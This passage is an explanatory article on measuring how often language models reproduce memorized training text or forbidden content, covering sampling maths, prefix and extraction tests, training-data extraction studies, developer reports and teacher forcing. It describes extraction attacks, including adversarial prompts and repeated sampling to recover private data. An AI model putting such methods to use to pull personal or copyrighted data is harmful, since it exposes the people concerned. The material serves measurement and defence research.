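# Estimating how often a language model emits memorized or forbidden content

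## What is being estimated

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write answers, drawing words at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Thousands of answers may be harmless before one copies a page of a novel word for word or gives working instructions for making a poison gas. People can estimate how often that happens, but the result depends heavily on what they count.

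Most of the work concerns two kinds of output, memorized text and forbidden content. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorized", loosely, to mean that a model assigns a specific training passage unusually high probability, a sign that the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) encode information about it. Such passages can include private details or copyrighted prose. Forbidden content is material that developers train their models to refuse to produce, such as instructions for a weapon.

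Researchers have often treated memorized and forbidden content as yes-or-no matters. The usual memorization test, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) describe and criticise in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, runs the model once on the opening of a training passage and checks whether the rest comes out. Safety tests commonly draw one or a few answers per harmful question, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A single answer gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in ten thousand. Yet people often need to know the frequency. A copyright claim is likely to depend on how often a model reproduces a passage in practice, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight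 language models*. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what will appear over billions of requests that did not appear in a small trial.

### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is a fixed list. Llama 1, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes one score for every token on the list. These scores, called logits, can be any real number, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

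P(v) = exp(y(v)) / Σ exp(y(u))

Here y(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

A decoding policy then picks one token. The program appends it to the text, the model scores possible next tokens for the longer text, and this repeats until the answer ends. Researchers call this autoregressive generation because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

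Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling instead draws a token at random after dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax. T = 1 keeps the model's own probabilities, a lower T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread out and fewer when one token dominates. Developers can combine these policies. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that they typically choose a temperature by ad hoc experiment, so there is no standard setting,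 and a probability means little unless the decoding policy is given with it.

Under any of the random policies, a prompt determines a probability distribution over answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They split a passage into a prefix, used as the prompt, and a suffix, the text that follows it in the book. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 produced the exact suffix 14.3% of the time. A slightly different wording had a probability of 14.8%, another near-copy had 6.7%, and other continuations made up the remaining 64% or so. Greedy decoding produces the 14.8% version every time, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that the model does not reproduce the passage exactly, even though a user who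 samples gets the exact text about once in seven tries.

### Five quantities

People use "how often" to mean at least five different things. In the table, p is the probability of a hit in one answer and n is the number of answers.

| Quantity | Question it answers | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | How likely is one answer to this prompt to be exactly this passage? | Multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens |
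| Elicitation probability | How likely is one answer to this prompt to show the target event? | Add the generation probabilities of all answers that count |
| Population average | How likely is a hit if the prompt is also a random pick? | Average the elicitation probability over prompts |
| Expected number of hits | How many hits will n answers contain on average? | n × p |
| Chance of at least one hit | How likely are n answers to contain any hit at all? | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |

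The generation probability is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, because the passage appears only if the sampler picks every token in turn. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token suffix whose tokens each have a 90% probability has an overall probability of about 0.5%. For 100 such tokens, the probability is under 0.003%. A generation probability of several percent is therefore remarkable for a long passage. Under greedy decoding, one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0.

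*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that an output sampled from a given query shows a specified behaviour. To estimate this probability, the tester first has to define a target event, a rule that determines whether each output counts. If the target event is "the answer is exactly this passage", the elicitation probability equals the generation probability. Any looser event includes more outputs, so its probability can only be higher. In the *Gatsby* example, a tester who also accepts the two near-copies gets at least 35.8% instead of 14.3%.

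The population average also requires a distribution of prompts, which might be the real traffic of a service, a collection of attacks, or something artificial. The same model can have a tiny average over ordinary traffic and a large one over attacks, and both figures are correct.

The last row is derived from the probability that every answer misses the target event. One answer misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent answers all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the prompts differ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives one minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

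### One in a million, a million times

Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-million probability (p = 10⁻⁶) of showing the target event, and the model gives a million answers. The expected number of hits is one, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. About 37% of batches of a million answers contain no hits, and another 37% contain exactly one. The average is still one because the remaining 26% contain two or more.

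The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use these numbers and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output as n × p, which gives 1. The approximation is close when n × p is small. For 10,000 answers it gives 1%, and the exact chance is 0.995%. At n × p = 1 it gives 100%, but the exact chance is 63%.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of draws that someone needs for a chosen chance of success q:

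n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

Hayes and colleagues use this to convert between a passage's generation probability and the number of tries needed to extract it. In one of their examples, the open model Pythia 12B reproduces a passage with a probability of 16.2% per try, so a user needs about six tries on average. Six tries give only a 65% chance of seeing the passage, and a 95% chance takes 17. For the one-in-a-million event, a 95% chance takes about three million answers.

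The right n depends on whose risk is being estimated. For a single user or attacker, n is the query budget, the number of answers that person can realistically draw, which a limit on requests can keep low. For a whole service, n is the total traffic. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion answers a day, an average hit probability of one in a million gives 2,500 expected hits a day. An average of one in a billion still gives 2.5 expected hits a day and a 92% chance of at least one.

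At that volume, the chance of at least one hit is close to 100% for all but the rarest events, so it no longer distinguishes a model with ten hits a day from one with ten thousand, but the expected count does. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, the chance of at least one hit is the more important measure, and p has to be far below 1/n for that chance to be small.

### Where the variation comes from

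Three things can vary in these estimates: the prompt, the tokens the sampler draws, and the passage or behaviour the tester looks for. Studies usually fix some of these, and their results are comparable only if they fix the same ones.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the randomness of sampling by running small models at temperature 0, where the prompt fully determines the output. They drew prompts from artificial distributions, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters, and estimated the share of prompts that produce the target token. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and estimated the probability over repeated answers to it. Jones and colleagues combine the two approaches by taking the elicitation probability of each prompt and studying how it is distributed across many prompts. Proper evaluation of these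 methods has to account for these differences. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats forecasting across queries and repeated sampling from one fixed query as separate, complementary lines of work.

Passages vary at least as much. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. An average over all the books would understate how much of those two the model had memorized, which matters because a copyright owner's claim is about a particular book.

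Whether the at-least-once formula applies also depends on the source of the variation. Suppose one prompt in a million always triggers the target event and the others never do. A million independently chosen prompts, with one answer each, have a 63% chance of producing at least one hit. If someone instead picks one prompt at random and sends it a million times, the chance of any hit is one in a million, but in that case all million answers are hits. The expected number of hits is one either way, because expected counts add up whether or not the draws are independent. The formula works for fresh prompts each time if p is the average over prompts. It also works for repeated draws from one prompt, but p must then be that prompt's own probability, so the average over prompts is the wrong p.

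### A known string or a judgement

A tester looking for memorized text already has the passage. They can detect an exact copy by comparing two strings, and if they have access to the model's token probabilities, they can compute the probability of generating the passage without sampling any answers. Near-copies complicate both tasks, but the tester can still compare them with a fixed text.

Forbidden content has no single text to match. Instructions for making a poison can be worded in any language, with the steps in a different order or placed inside a story. The elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these wordings, which are too many to list. A detector therefore has to read each answer and decide whether it counts. The detector may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

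Jones and colleagues tried three definitions of the target event when they tested whether models would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. The first and narrowest was that the model outputs one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. Its probability takes little compute to calculate, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. The second was that the model produces a telling keyword at its place in that sentence. This probability takes just as little compute, but it matters only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third was that a sampled answer is useful, which they checked by looking for the keyword anywhere in it. This definition comes closest to the real concern, but it takes the most compute because it requires repeated sampling. The keyword check is also rough, since a safety warning that names the chemical contains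 the keyword too.

A language model acting as judge handles varied wording better, but it makes mistakes, and large samples magnify their effect. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several models and had an automated judge score the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer under greedy decoding, and 74.0% drew at least one in 10,000 samples at temperature 1. This jump would be expected if many questions have small but real elicitation probabilities, but judge error alone could produce roughly the same result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe questions would show at least one "hit" by the at-least-once formula. The same judge found hits for only 17.9% of the questions with Olmo 3 7B, which suggests that its false alarms are much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

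## Discoverable and extractable memorization

The probability that a model reproduces a passage depends on the prompt, so anyone measuring memorization has to choose which prompts to use. A tester can give the model the real opening of a training passage, prompt it as an outsider who has never seen the training data would, or send the kind of request that ordinary users send. People call all of the results "memorization rates", but the rates have different denominators.

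| Prompt | What the tester needs | What the figure usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| The true prefix of a training passage | The training data, or at least the passage | Share of tested passages that the model completes correctly |
| Text chosen without the training data | A large index to check outputs against | Share of output tokens inside copied strings, or the number of different copied strings |
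| An ordinary request | A large index to check outputs against | Share of output characters inside copied strings |

### Prompts from the training data

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out the version of the prefix test that most later work follows. They call a string s "extractable with k tokens of context" if the training data contains a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. For instance, if a sentence in the training data ends in a phone number, the tester prompts the model with the sentence up to the number and checks whether it outputs the right digits.

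They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, because its training set, the Pile, is public. The Pile contains 825 GB of books, web pages, code and other text. Testing all of it would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew samples. One sample was uniformly random. Another took 1,000 sequences from each of many levels of repetition, which gave text that occurs hundreds of times in the Pile as much weight as text that occurs a few times. The suffix was always the last 50 tokens, or about 25 words, and the prefix was everything before it.

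In the sample balanced by repetition, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. Carlini and colleagues use the term "discoverability phenomenon" for memorization that shows up only when the prompt is long enough. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of sequences completed.

The choice of sample made an even bigger difference. In the uniform sample, the same model completed only about 7% of sequences that were 1,000 tokens long. GPT-2 XL, an older model that was not trained on the Pile, completed about 2%, so some of these suffixes are easy for any capable model to predict. From the uniform sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the larger model but not from GPT-2 XL. A report could therefore correctly give this model's memorization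 rate as 65%, 7% or 1%, depending on what it measured.

The test also depends on having the right training data. Meta trained its OPT models on a dataset that partly overlaps with the Pile. When Carlini and colleagues prompted OPT with text from the Pile, even the 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo. They could not tell whether Meta's data cleaning had reduced memorization or they were testing OPT on the wrong text. Developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data secret, so only they can estimate a rate for the whole dataset. Outsiders can still test works they suspect are in it, such as well-known books.

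Carlini and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. On average, it found less than 2 percentage points more memorization than greedy decoding. They left out random sampling because they wanted to find as much memorization as possible, and sampling favours novel text. Hayes and colleagues later proposed (n, p)-discoverable extraction to count what users can obtain by sampling repeatedly.

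A chat program wraps each message in formatting, called a template, that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. If the tester puts the prefix in the user's turn, the template separates it from the suffix, which followed it directly in training. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that adding the template substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and prefix length in the experiment. With the template, the test measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with the suffix. This is closer to what a chat user sees, but it is weaker evidence of what the model has memorized.

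### Prompts from outside the training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, renamed the property that the prefix test measures and gave the word "extractable" a new meaning. Let X be the training set, Gen(p) the model's output for prompt p, and p‖x the string p followed by the string x. Their two definitions are:

- **Discoverable memorization:** for an example p‖x in X, x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.
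- **Extractable memorization:** an example x in X is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.

The equation is the same for both, but the training data determines the prompt p for discoverable memorization, while someone has to find p for extractable memorization. The result for extractable memorization therefore depends on how they search and how many queries they can make. A string that nobody can extract today may become extractable when someone finds a better prompt.

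The 2023 definition of extractable memorization also sets no minimum probability for the output, and read literally, it allows the adversary to paste a passage into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Earlier extraction research ruled out such prompts. The 2026 definition from Cooper and colleagues instead requires a comparison with text that the model cannot have memorized, and near-certain generation within a realistic query budget.

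To measure extraction without using the training data in the prompts, Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and had each model generate a billion tokens. In earlier work on GPT-2, researchers had checked outputs for copied text by hand with web searches and confirmed only about 600 memorized examples. Nasr and colleagues automated the check by searching the models' public training sets with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a dataset that lets a program look up an exact string quickly.

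They counted an output as a success if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. To choose this length, they looked for overlaps between the training data and news articles written after that data was collected. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that number to be safe. They also discarded strings with little variety, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

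Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.44% of generated tokens were part of copied strings. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. Nasr and colleagues put more weight on the number of different strings, because a model that repeated one memorized sentence thousands of times would have a high rate but reveal very little. That number is the right measure for judging how much private data could leak, but the token rate is more useful for estimating how often copied text appears. The rate still describes responses to random snippets of Wikipedia rather than to real requests.

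To test models whose training data is secret, Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into a 9 TB index of mostly web text. A long match in this index is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the index is missing much of what the models trained on. This complicates comparisons between models. Mistral 7B had a measured memorization rate of 0.515%, while Falcon 7B had 0.069%. Part of this gap could arise because Mistral's training data resembles the index more closely, though Nasr and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

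GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had a rate of 0.02% on a version of the test adapted for chat. Other prompts extracted more than 10,000 different training examples from it, so a chat model can have a low rate on this test and still have memorized training data.

### Estimating the total

The number of different copied strings found in these models' output was still growing almost linearly after several hundred billion tokens, so a sample of a billion tokens falls far short of revealing everything they memorized. Early results were also a poor guide to the total. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more memorized text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but its output of new strings slowed sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it.

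Nasr and colleagues therefore tried to estimate how many strings they would find with unlimited queries. They first considered mark-and-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The ecologist catches and marks N fish, returns them, and later catches K fish, of which L have marks. The estimated population is N × K / L. With 1,000 marked fish and a later catch of 500, including 50 marked ones, the estimate is 10,000.

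The formula works only if every memorized string is equally likely to appear in a sample, but models produce some strings far more often than others. Suppose a model can produce 10,000 memorized strings, but 1,000 of them account for nearly all of its copying. Two samples will then contain mostly the same 1,000 strings, and the formula will give a total not far above 1,000.

Good–Turing estimation allows for some items appearing more often than others. In its simplest form, the probability that the next draw will be new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws so far. If a model has produced 1,000 copied strings, counting repeats, and 300 of them have appeared only once, the next copied string has about a 30% chance of being new. To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues simulated many more draws, each time picking an outcome from the estimated probabilities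 and updating the counts as if it had happened.

The researchers checked the prediction for GPT-Neo 6B by generating more text. The first billion tokens the model generated contained 591,475 different copied strings, from which the method projected a total of about 3.6 million. With 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million, over eight times the projection. The method underestimates because a small sample contains almost no information about strings too rare to have appeared in it, and it does better with more data. It still gave better lower bounds than the other standard estimators they tried. An extrapolated total is therefore good evidence for a lower bound on how much a model has memorized, but not for an upper bound.

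### Are they upper and lower bounds?

Researchers often describe discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what a model has memorized, and the results of actual extraction as a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues use this description too, but one of their experiments shows where it fails. They took 16,647 sequences from the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had tested on GPT-Neo 6B with true prefixes, and checked which of these sequences also appeared in the several hundred billion tokens the model had generated from Wikipedia snippets.

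| | True prefix worked | True prefix failed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared without the training data | 1,799 | 618 |
| Did not appear | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The true prefixes uncovered 5,010 sequences (30.1%), and the snippets uncovered 2,417 (14.5%). The model also produced about 36% of the 5,010 without the prefixes, far more than earlier work had suggested. These percentages do not apply to the whole Pile, because 30.1% is much higher than the rates in Carlini and colleagues' uniform sample.

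The prefix test does not give a true upper bound, because 618 sequences failed it but passed the snippet test. These were about a quarter of the sequences that the snippet test found. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding is the cause, since it gave each sequence only one chance in the prefix test.

Changing the prompt or the model version also reveals memorization that a test with a single prefix misses. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested 100,000 training sequences on the open Pythia models and counted a passage as extracted if any of several attempts succeeded. Longer prefixes worked better on average, but some passages came out only with a shorter one, so combining prefix lengths found more than the longest prefix alone. Combining versions of the same model saved at different points in training found up to 1.5 times as much as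 one version. Combining several kinds of variation roughly doubled the total.

The prefix test can also miss copying because it checks the output against only one suffix. A model may instead continue with a different passage from its training data. Carlini and colleagues checked for this in sequences that occur about 100 times in the Pile. The model's output matched the true suffix in 15.8% of cases, but the prompt and output together appeared in the training data in 32.6%.

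The prefix test can also overcount memorization, because a model can complete predictable text that it never saw. In the sample balanced by repetition, GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the suffixes, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. More attempts make this problem worse. The workshop paper *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* found that stronger extraction tests often flag more samples as memorized but also tend to have higher false-positive rates. Part of the doubling that More and colleagues report could therefore be predictable text, although they argue that trying more prompts does not make every passage extractable. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue in their study of books that a longer prefix exposes more memorization only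 if there is more memorization to expose.

The prefix rate is thus not an upper bound on what the model has memorized or on what an outsider can extract. It is still a reasonable screening test, because a true prefix usually helps the model reproduce the text more than an outsider's prompt could.

The lower bound is more reliable. If the matches are genuine, the strings that Nasr and colleagues extracted are obtainable, and a more determined attacker could only add to them. The bound fails if the matches are boilerplate or stock phrases that the model could have written without memorizing them, which becomes more likely as the minimum match length gets shorter. It also doesn't measure how much copied text ordinary users see, since their requests might draw out much less than random snippets of Wikipedia do.

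### Ordinary requests

OpenAI has argued that extraction attacks break its usage policies and that models otherwise rarely repeat their training data. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 harmless prompts covering 15 tasks, including short stories, tutorials, film reviews and encyclopedia articles.

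They compared the models' answers with 10 TB of public web text and measured the share of characters that belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters. If a match overlapped with the user's prompt, they subtracted the overlap, so repeating a quotation from the prompt did not count. The average share ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

The 7% to 15% figure is a share of characters, not the share of answers that are copies, and most of the matches are short. Fifty characters is about a third of the 50-token minimum in the extraction studies. Some matches of this length are distinctive, but others are phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

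Copying in ordinary use can therefore be accurately described as common or rare, depending on how long a match must be to count. The 0.01% figure is also imprecise, because with eleven models and a few thousand prompts it amounts to only a handful of answers. One was a 1,170-character piece of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

Text that explains or informs had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. A service that people use mainly for reference questions would therefore have a higher rate than one they use for stories, even with the same model. Code appeared in six of the nine longest copied strings that Aerni and colleagues examined, although none of the prompts was specifically a coding task.

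To find out how much of the overlap is coincidence, Aerni and colleagues compared the models' answers with human writing from after the training cut-offs. For short stories and explanations, the median human text had no 50-character match, while the median overlap for models was as high as 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with human text averaging more than 7% overlap. Of the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of earlier reviews. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the cut-offs, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests that memorization accounts for a good part of the overlap, and stock phrasing for much of the rest.

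Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average, from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models. But some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters, so a developer who tracked only the average could greatly overestimate how well the instruction worked.

All of these prompts came from researchers or public collections, so the averages depend on the mix they chose. Aerni and colleagues also searched for copied text in real chatbot conversations from two public datasets, 58,164 from WildChat and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found rates similar to those in the main experiment, although the conversations involved older models.

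The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and a court ordered the company to hand over a much larger sample of real traffic, 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that leaves out business, education and API customers (developers who reach the models through their own software). OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those, but the judges refused, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

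The refusal matters for estimating a rate because a keyword search could miss an article that ChatGPT reproduced without naming the newspaper, and because a rate must also count conversations without copied text in its denominator. If one conversation in a million contained a long copied passage, a random sample of 20 million would include about 20 of them. If the rate were one in 100 million, the chance of finding any would be about 18%. Any rate from this sample would apply to conversations, which can contain many answers, and would average over two years of changing models and safeguards.

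In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show what users received without the filter, so a copying rate measured from them would not describe the current service. The news coverage gives no copying rate for either set, and a protective order covers the 20 million conversations.

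### What developers publish

Developers' own reports mostly use the prefix test. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) defines the memorization rate as the share of the model's generations that match its training data. Every generation in the test starts from a 50-token training prefix, so the rate doesn't measure how often everyday answers contain copied text. The report counts a 50-token continuation as exactly memorized if every token matches the true suffix, and as approximately memorized if small changes, within an edit distance of 10%, would turn it into that suffix.

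The report plots the rates on a logarithmic axis and gives only comparisons in the text. Gemma 3 models memorize much less than earlier ones, and approximate memorization is about 24 times as common as exact memorization on average. The exact rate alone therefore leaves out most of the copying that the test found.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its larger commercial models, applies the same test to more than 700,000 training documents and adds a second test that does not start from training text. For the second test, Google sent 3,750 prompts designed to push the model out of its usual chat behaviour. The prompts succeeded about 59% of the time for Gemini 2.5. Around 0.2% of the text produced by the successful prompts matched training data, and much of the matching text was boilerplate. Because the 0.2% excludes failed prompts, it is not a rate per prompt or a rate for ordinary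 use.

Both reports say that Google found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. The software it used flags personal data very broadly, so it is less likely to have missed any. But Google checked only the memorized outputs, and the reports don't state how many there were. That number matters because finding no personal information in ten outputs is much weaker evidence than finding none in 10,000.

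Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 also relied on the greedy prefix test, according to Hayes and colleagues, who warn that such figures could differ substantially from what users see. The memorization sections of Google's two reports do not name a decoding policy. They also do not compare the results with text that the models never saw, so readers cannot tell how much of each rate comes from predictable text. A 50-token prefix also uncovers less memorization than a longer one would. An average can also hide the few works that a model has memorized almost completely, as with the books that Cooper and colleagues tested.

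These gaps matter less when Google compares its own models under the same test. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that Google trained with differential privacy, which provably limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Google ran the prefix test on about a million training samples and detected no memorization in this model, but it detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. The protection is weaker for text that appears in many training examples, because the limit applies to each example separately. Carlini and colleagues make the same objection to differential privacy in general.

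Google has since published less about memorization. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no rate and says only that the company filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation.

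## Computing the probability of a known passage

Someone who has a passage and the model's weights can calculate exactly how likely the model is to generate the passage, without sampling any answers. The calculation takes less computing time than generating one answer of the same length. It can also distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, which would take billions of answers to do by sampling.

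### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing feeds the model the true text instead of tokens picked by a sampler. The tester runs the prefix and suffix through the model together, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The tester then looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the true text.

If each word in the text "the orange cat" is one token and "the" is the prefix, the scores after "the" give the probability of "orange", and the scores after "the orange" give the probability of "cat". The product of the two is the probability that a sampler starting from "the" generates "orange cat".

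For a longer passage, the steps are:

1. Run the model once on the prefix followed by the suffix, and keep the logits at every position.
2. Apply the decoding policy, such as a temperature or a top-k limit, to the logits for each suffix token to get probabilities.
3. Read off the probability of the true token at each position. The logits at the last prefix token give the probability of the first suffix token.
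4. Add the logarithms of these probabilities, and convert the sum back into a probability.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids products so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Suppose a suffix has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.0513, so the sum is −2.565, and the generation probability is e^(−2.565), or about 7.7%.

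Hayes and colleagues originally fed the passage to the model one token at a time. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues pointed out that a single pass gives the logits for every position, because the model can process the whole known text in parallel. This is faster than the greedy prefix test, which has to generate the suffix token by token. The decoding policy is used only in step 2, so the tester can reuse the same logits to compare temperatures or values of k. They can also move the boundary between prefix and suffix without running the model again.

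The calculated probability should match the frequency observed in repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,000 answers from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated ones. The calculation works only for exact copies, because a passage has far too many near-copies to score each one.

### Who can run the calculation

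Teacher forcing requires the model's token probabilities for a text the tester chooses. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for others to download and run. Commercial interfaces often return only the finished answer. Some also return probabilities, but commonly just for the tokens the model generated and a few alternatives at each position. If the next token of the passage is not among them, the tester cannot read its probability.

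These limits likely exist partly because token probabilities contain much more information about a model than its answers do, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation. Chat templates are another obstacle because they separate the prefix from the suffix.

An outsider without access to the model's probabilities has to sample answers and count the copies. For a passage with a generation probability of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one copy. Developers have full access to their own models, so they could report generation probabilities with no more computation than the greedy rates they have usually published. A probability calculated from the weights doesn't account for any filter a service applies to its answers, so users may see fewer copies than the probability implies.

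### From a probability to a number of tries

Hayes and colleagues write p_z for the probability that one sample from a passage's prefix produces the exact suffix, and use it to define (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets the definition if n independent samples produce the suffix at least once with probability p or more. The older greedy test is the special case where n and p are both 1.

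By the at-least-once formula, the condition is:

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

Moving the terms around gives (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). The logarithm of 1 − p_z is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the suffix with 50 tokens at 0.95 each, p_z is 7.7%. A 95% chance of extracting it takes log(0.05) / log(0.923) = 37.4 tries, rounded up to 38. When p_z is small, a 95% chance takes about three times as many tries as the average number needed. For the 16.2% passage from Pythia 12B, it takes 17 tries, against an average of about six.

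Choosing n and p sets a minimum generation probability. Solving the condition for p_z gives p_z ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). A 50% chance within 17 tries and a 99.9% chance within 169 tries both require a p_z of about 4%, so the two settings select the same passages.

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend specific values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success among many failures is enough. A developer worried about this would use a large n and a small p. A limit on requests helps only if attackers cannot get around it by opening more accounts.

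### The Enron emails

The main experiment used emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public during the investigation into its collapse. The emails are part of the Pile, the training set of the Pythia models (2023) and GPT-Neo (2021). Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 examples and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. They used top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1.

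| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate with top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The greedy rate is lower because greedy decoding misses a suffix if even one of its tokens is not the most probable at that position. The maximum rate is what a user with unlimited tries would reach, so it includes every suffix with a probability above zero.

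The maximum depends heavily on the decoding policy. With k = 40, a suffix has a probability above zero only if each of its 50 tokens is among the model's 40 most likely choices at that position. For Pythia 2.8B, about nine in ten suffixes fail this condition. With plain temperature sampling, no token has a probability of exactly zero, so the maximum would be 100% for any model and any text. Cooper and colleagues describe the maximum as a very loose upper bound on the extraction of memorized text, since it can include text the model produces without having memorized it.

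Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. This holds for the difference between the two rates, which grows from 7.7 percentage points for Pythia 2.8B to 13 for Pythia 12B, but not for their ratio, which falls from about seven to about five.

#### How many tries it takes to pass the greedy rate

With a realistic number of tries, the new rate can be higher or lower than the greedy rate. For Pythia 2.8B, it overtakes the greedy rate at these budgets:

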